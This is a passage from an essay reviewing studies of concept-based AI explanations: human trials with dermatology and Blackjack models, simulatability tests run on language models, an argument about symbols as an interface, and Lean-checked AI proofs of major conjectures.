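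The doctors were right 78.3% of the time, but none made diagnoses without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped. Those who moved a slider at least once were about as accurate as those who never did (78.6% versus 78.0%).

The doctors agreed with the model's first answer on 66% of the images for which they moved a slider, and on 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues note that 66% is closer to the model's actual accuracy of 70%, and infer that the sliders helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. But the doctors may have moved the sliders because they already doubted the answer. Nor does a matching percentage mean they trusted the model in the right cases. If the model got seven of ten diagnoses right, a doctor could agree with seven of its answers, including all three wrong ones, and get only four diagnoses right.

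In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played a simplified version of Blackjack. A model read the cards and suggested moves. The concepts included the total value of the player's hand. One version of the model chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The other did so 81.3% of the time, because some of the cards in its training data had a different design. The table shows how often players chose the best move.

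| Support | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Adjustable concepts, never changed | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Adjustable concepts, changed at least once | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw fixed concepts did significantly better than those who saw only a suggested move. Changing the concepts seemed to help only with the less accurate model, and the overall effect was not significant. With 13 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

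Furby and colleagues warn that interventions can lead to too much trust, because players agreed with the model 87% of the time when they changed a concept and 77% when they didn't. But the 87% includes agreement with answers the model gave after the change. Agreement with its first suggestion was 77% in both cases. Players could have moved the sliders until the model recommended the move they already wanted. With the accurate model, the bigger problem was too little trust, since anyone who always followed its advice would have beaten every group in the table.

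When participants in the study changed a model's concept values, the values usually became more accurate, but the model's answers mostly did not improve, except with the less accurate Blackjack model. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues think the models gave the concepts different weights than people would. If so, someone can correct a finding that a dermatologist considers important and see no effect on the diagnosis.

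People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such tests. On a questionnaire about explanation quality, scored from 0 to 1, players who had seen only the accurate model's suggested moves averaged 0.74, while the other groups averaged between 0.71 and 0.78.

### How many concepts people can use

A person can check six concepts for one photograph, but few people would check the 112 bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' model, let alone the 33,000 concepts in Steerling-8B. Furby and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. The study measured preference, not how many concepts people can use well, but it influenced both later studies. Furby and colleagues put their concepts in a scrolling list, and Bogani and colleagues limited theirs to six.

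The experiments on people have therefore used much smaller bottlenecks than many of the experiments on accuracy. Six concepts may be enough to tell two sparrow species apart, but not to distinguish 200 species. A designer could keep a long list and show only the most important concepts for each image, but the hidden concepts would still affect the answer. A user who corrected every concept shown might not understand why the model was still wrong.

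### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers. Researchers call this simulatability, and Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, describe a test with three phases. A person first learns what the task is and may see a general explanation of the model. The person then studies examples of the model's answers, possibly with an explanation of each. Finally, the person predicts the model's answers to new examples without any explanations, since these could give the answers away. The score is the share of predictions that match:

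simulatability = (number of examples where the person's prediction equals the model's answer) / (number of examples)

A reader's prediction is right if it matches the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and its explanation shows that it treats "slow" as a serious fault. If a new review calls a film "slow, tender and beautiful", a reader who has understood the model should predict "negative", although the review is obviously positive.

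This test is less informative when the model is usually right. If the model classifies 95% of reviews correctly, a person who knows nothing about it but understands the reviews perfectly will correctly predict 95% of the model's answers. Researchers therefore have to compare people who saw explanations with people who didn't, and the gain may be hard to detect.

Earlier studies with people have had conflicting results. Bogani and colleagues cite some in which concepts helped people predict a model's answers, while Furby and colleagues cite others in which concepts worked less well than other explanations.

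Such studies are expensive, so Poché and colleagues used language models in place of people. They tested explanations of ordinary text classifiers, including one that sorted short biographies into ten professions. They extracted the concepts from the trained classifiers' internal numbers, and the explanations described each concept by the words that activated it most or by a label that another language model suggested. Running the test on GPT-4o-mini in 24,560 set-ups cost about seven dollars.

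The results suggest that a bad explanation can be worse than none. Of five methods for extracting concepts, three ranked above giving no explanation and two ranked below. The lists of words did better than the suggested labels, which did worse than no explanation on half of the datasets. Two versions of Gemini produced similar rankings.

When the professions had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini probably inferred the right profession without using the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with "Class_0", so that the language model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the task.

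Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models' results correlated well with people's, but acknowledge nobody has shown that people would rank these explanations in the same order as the models. Agreement between GPT and Gemini doesn't settle this, because the two may share strengths that people lack. Both will process every line of a 2,000-token prompt, for example, while a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants never touched the controls. Researchers could still save effort by using language models to rule out the worst explanations before testing the rest on people.

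### Symbols as an interface

In these experiments, the model used the concepts in reaching its answer. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that symbols may soon matter more outside the machine than inside it. Every model of the world leaves things out, and in Sun's view explicit reasoning over symbols makes up for what is missing. As machines build richer models, they should need such reasoning less. People will still need symbols to specify what a machine should do and to check whether it has done it, because their memory and attention remain limited.

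Sun's main example is a traffic light. Drivers can't keep track of every vehicle's speed and direction, so the light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green. Self-driving cars that tracked everything and exchanged information might not need the light, but it would stay because people would still need it. A pedestrian can't inspect the internal numbers of a hundred cars, and a city can't write laws about them.

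No experiment supports this argument, and its claim about machines is the weaker half. Even cars with perfect information would have to agree on who goes first, and the messages they exchanged to do so would be symbols. Today's strongest models also use explicit symbols heavily when they write programs and formal proofs, and GPT-6 Astra invented its own notation for the games in ARC-AGI-3. Sun accepts that machines will keep using symbols where these make computation easier, so it is unclear how much their use will decline.

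The claim that people understand and correct concept-based systems better has more support, but the symbols have to mean the same thing to the person and the system. The driving model that labels pedestrians as red lights would pass a check that relies on its own labels. People and AI can also interpret ordinary words differently. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a request for a poster that should appeal to a five-year-old, which the person may mean as less text and the AI may take as more cartoons.

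Sun also thinks that an explanation doesn't have to reproduce a machine's internal computation, as long as it helps people understand, predict and trust the machine. This works for a rule about behaviour, such as "stop at a red light", because people can compare the rule with what the car does. It is riskier for an explanation of how a machine reaches its answers. If someone described the grass-detecting network as looking for a cat chasing a dog, the description would predict every answer in the test set but fail for a chase indoors, where there is no grass.

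### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is a good test of how much symbols help people, because a formal proof consists entirely of symbols and explicit rules. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. An AI research system running a non-public Anthropic model found the proof, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

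The conjecture concerns whether quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits with far fewer reads than ordinary computers. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the connection. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. A bit's influence is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's example has four bits:

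f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. The same is true of x₂.

According to the conjecture, however many bits there are, at least one has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree. If this is true, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the probability hardly varies. It needs more reads than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

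A patient reader can follow this argument, which Aaronson and Ambainis worked out themselves. It explains why the conjecture matters, but people had to read the new proof to understand why it is true.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had read and understood it. Four researchers at Stanford and MIT, who had earlier proved a special case, wrote an exposition of the proof. The certificate established that the theorem was true, but it could not give Aaronson the understanding he hoped to get from the exposition.

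The gap is wider for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's models later that month. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof the next day, although Alpöge released no paper explaining it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct its ideas. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who says "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

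Every symbol in that code has an exact definition and every step follows an explicit rule, but the code is too long for anyone to take in as a whole. Symbols alone do not make reasoning understandable to people, and a long list of concepts has the same problem.

These proofs show that symbols can help people check a result without helping them understand it, though Sun groups the two together as benefits of symbols. Formal symbols are excellent for checking. Aaronson noted that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one. To rely on a certificate, people need to read only the theorem and its definitions, which may be much shorter than the proof. They do have to read these carefully, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, just as a bottleneck can't check whether "striped chest" refers to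 stripes.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that checking isn't enough even in mathematics, because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since a theorem can be true whether or not anyone understands why. They also point out that proofs by human mathematicians often contain gaps and small mistakes. Such a proof may be less certain than a Lean certificate, but a reader may still learn more from it. McBurnett reports that Terence Tao wants his fellow mathematicians to give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for explaining it.
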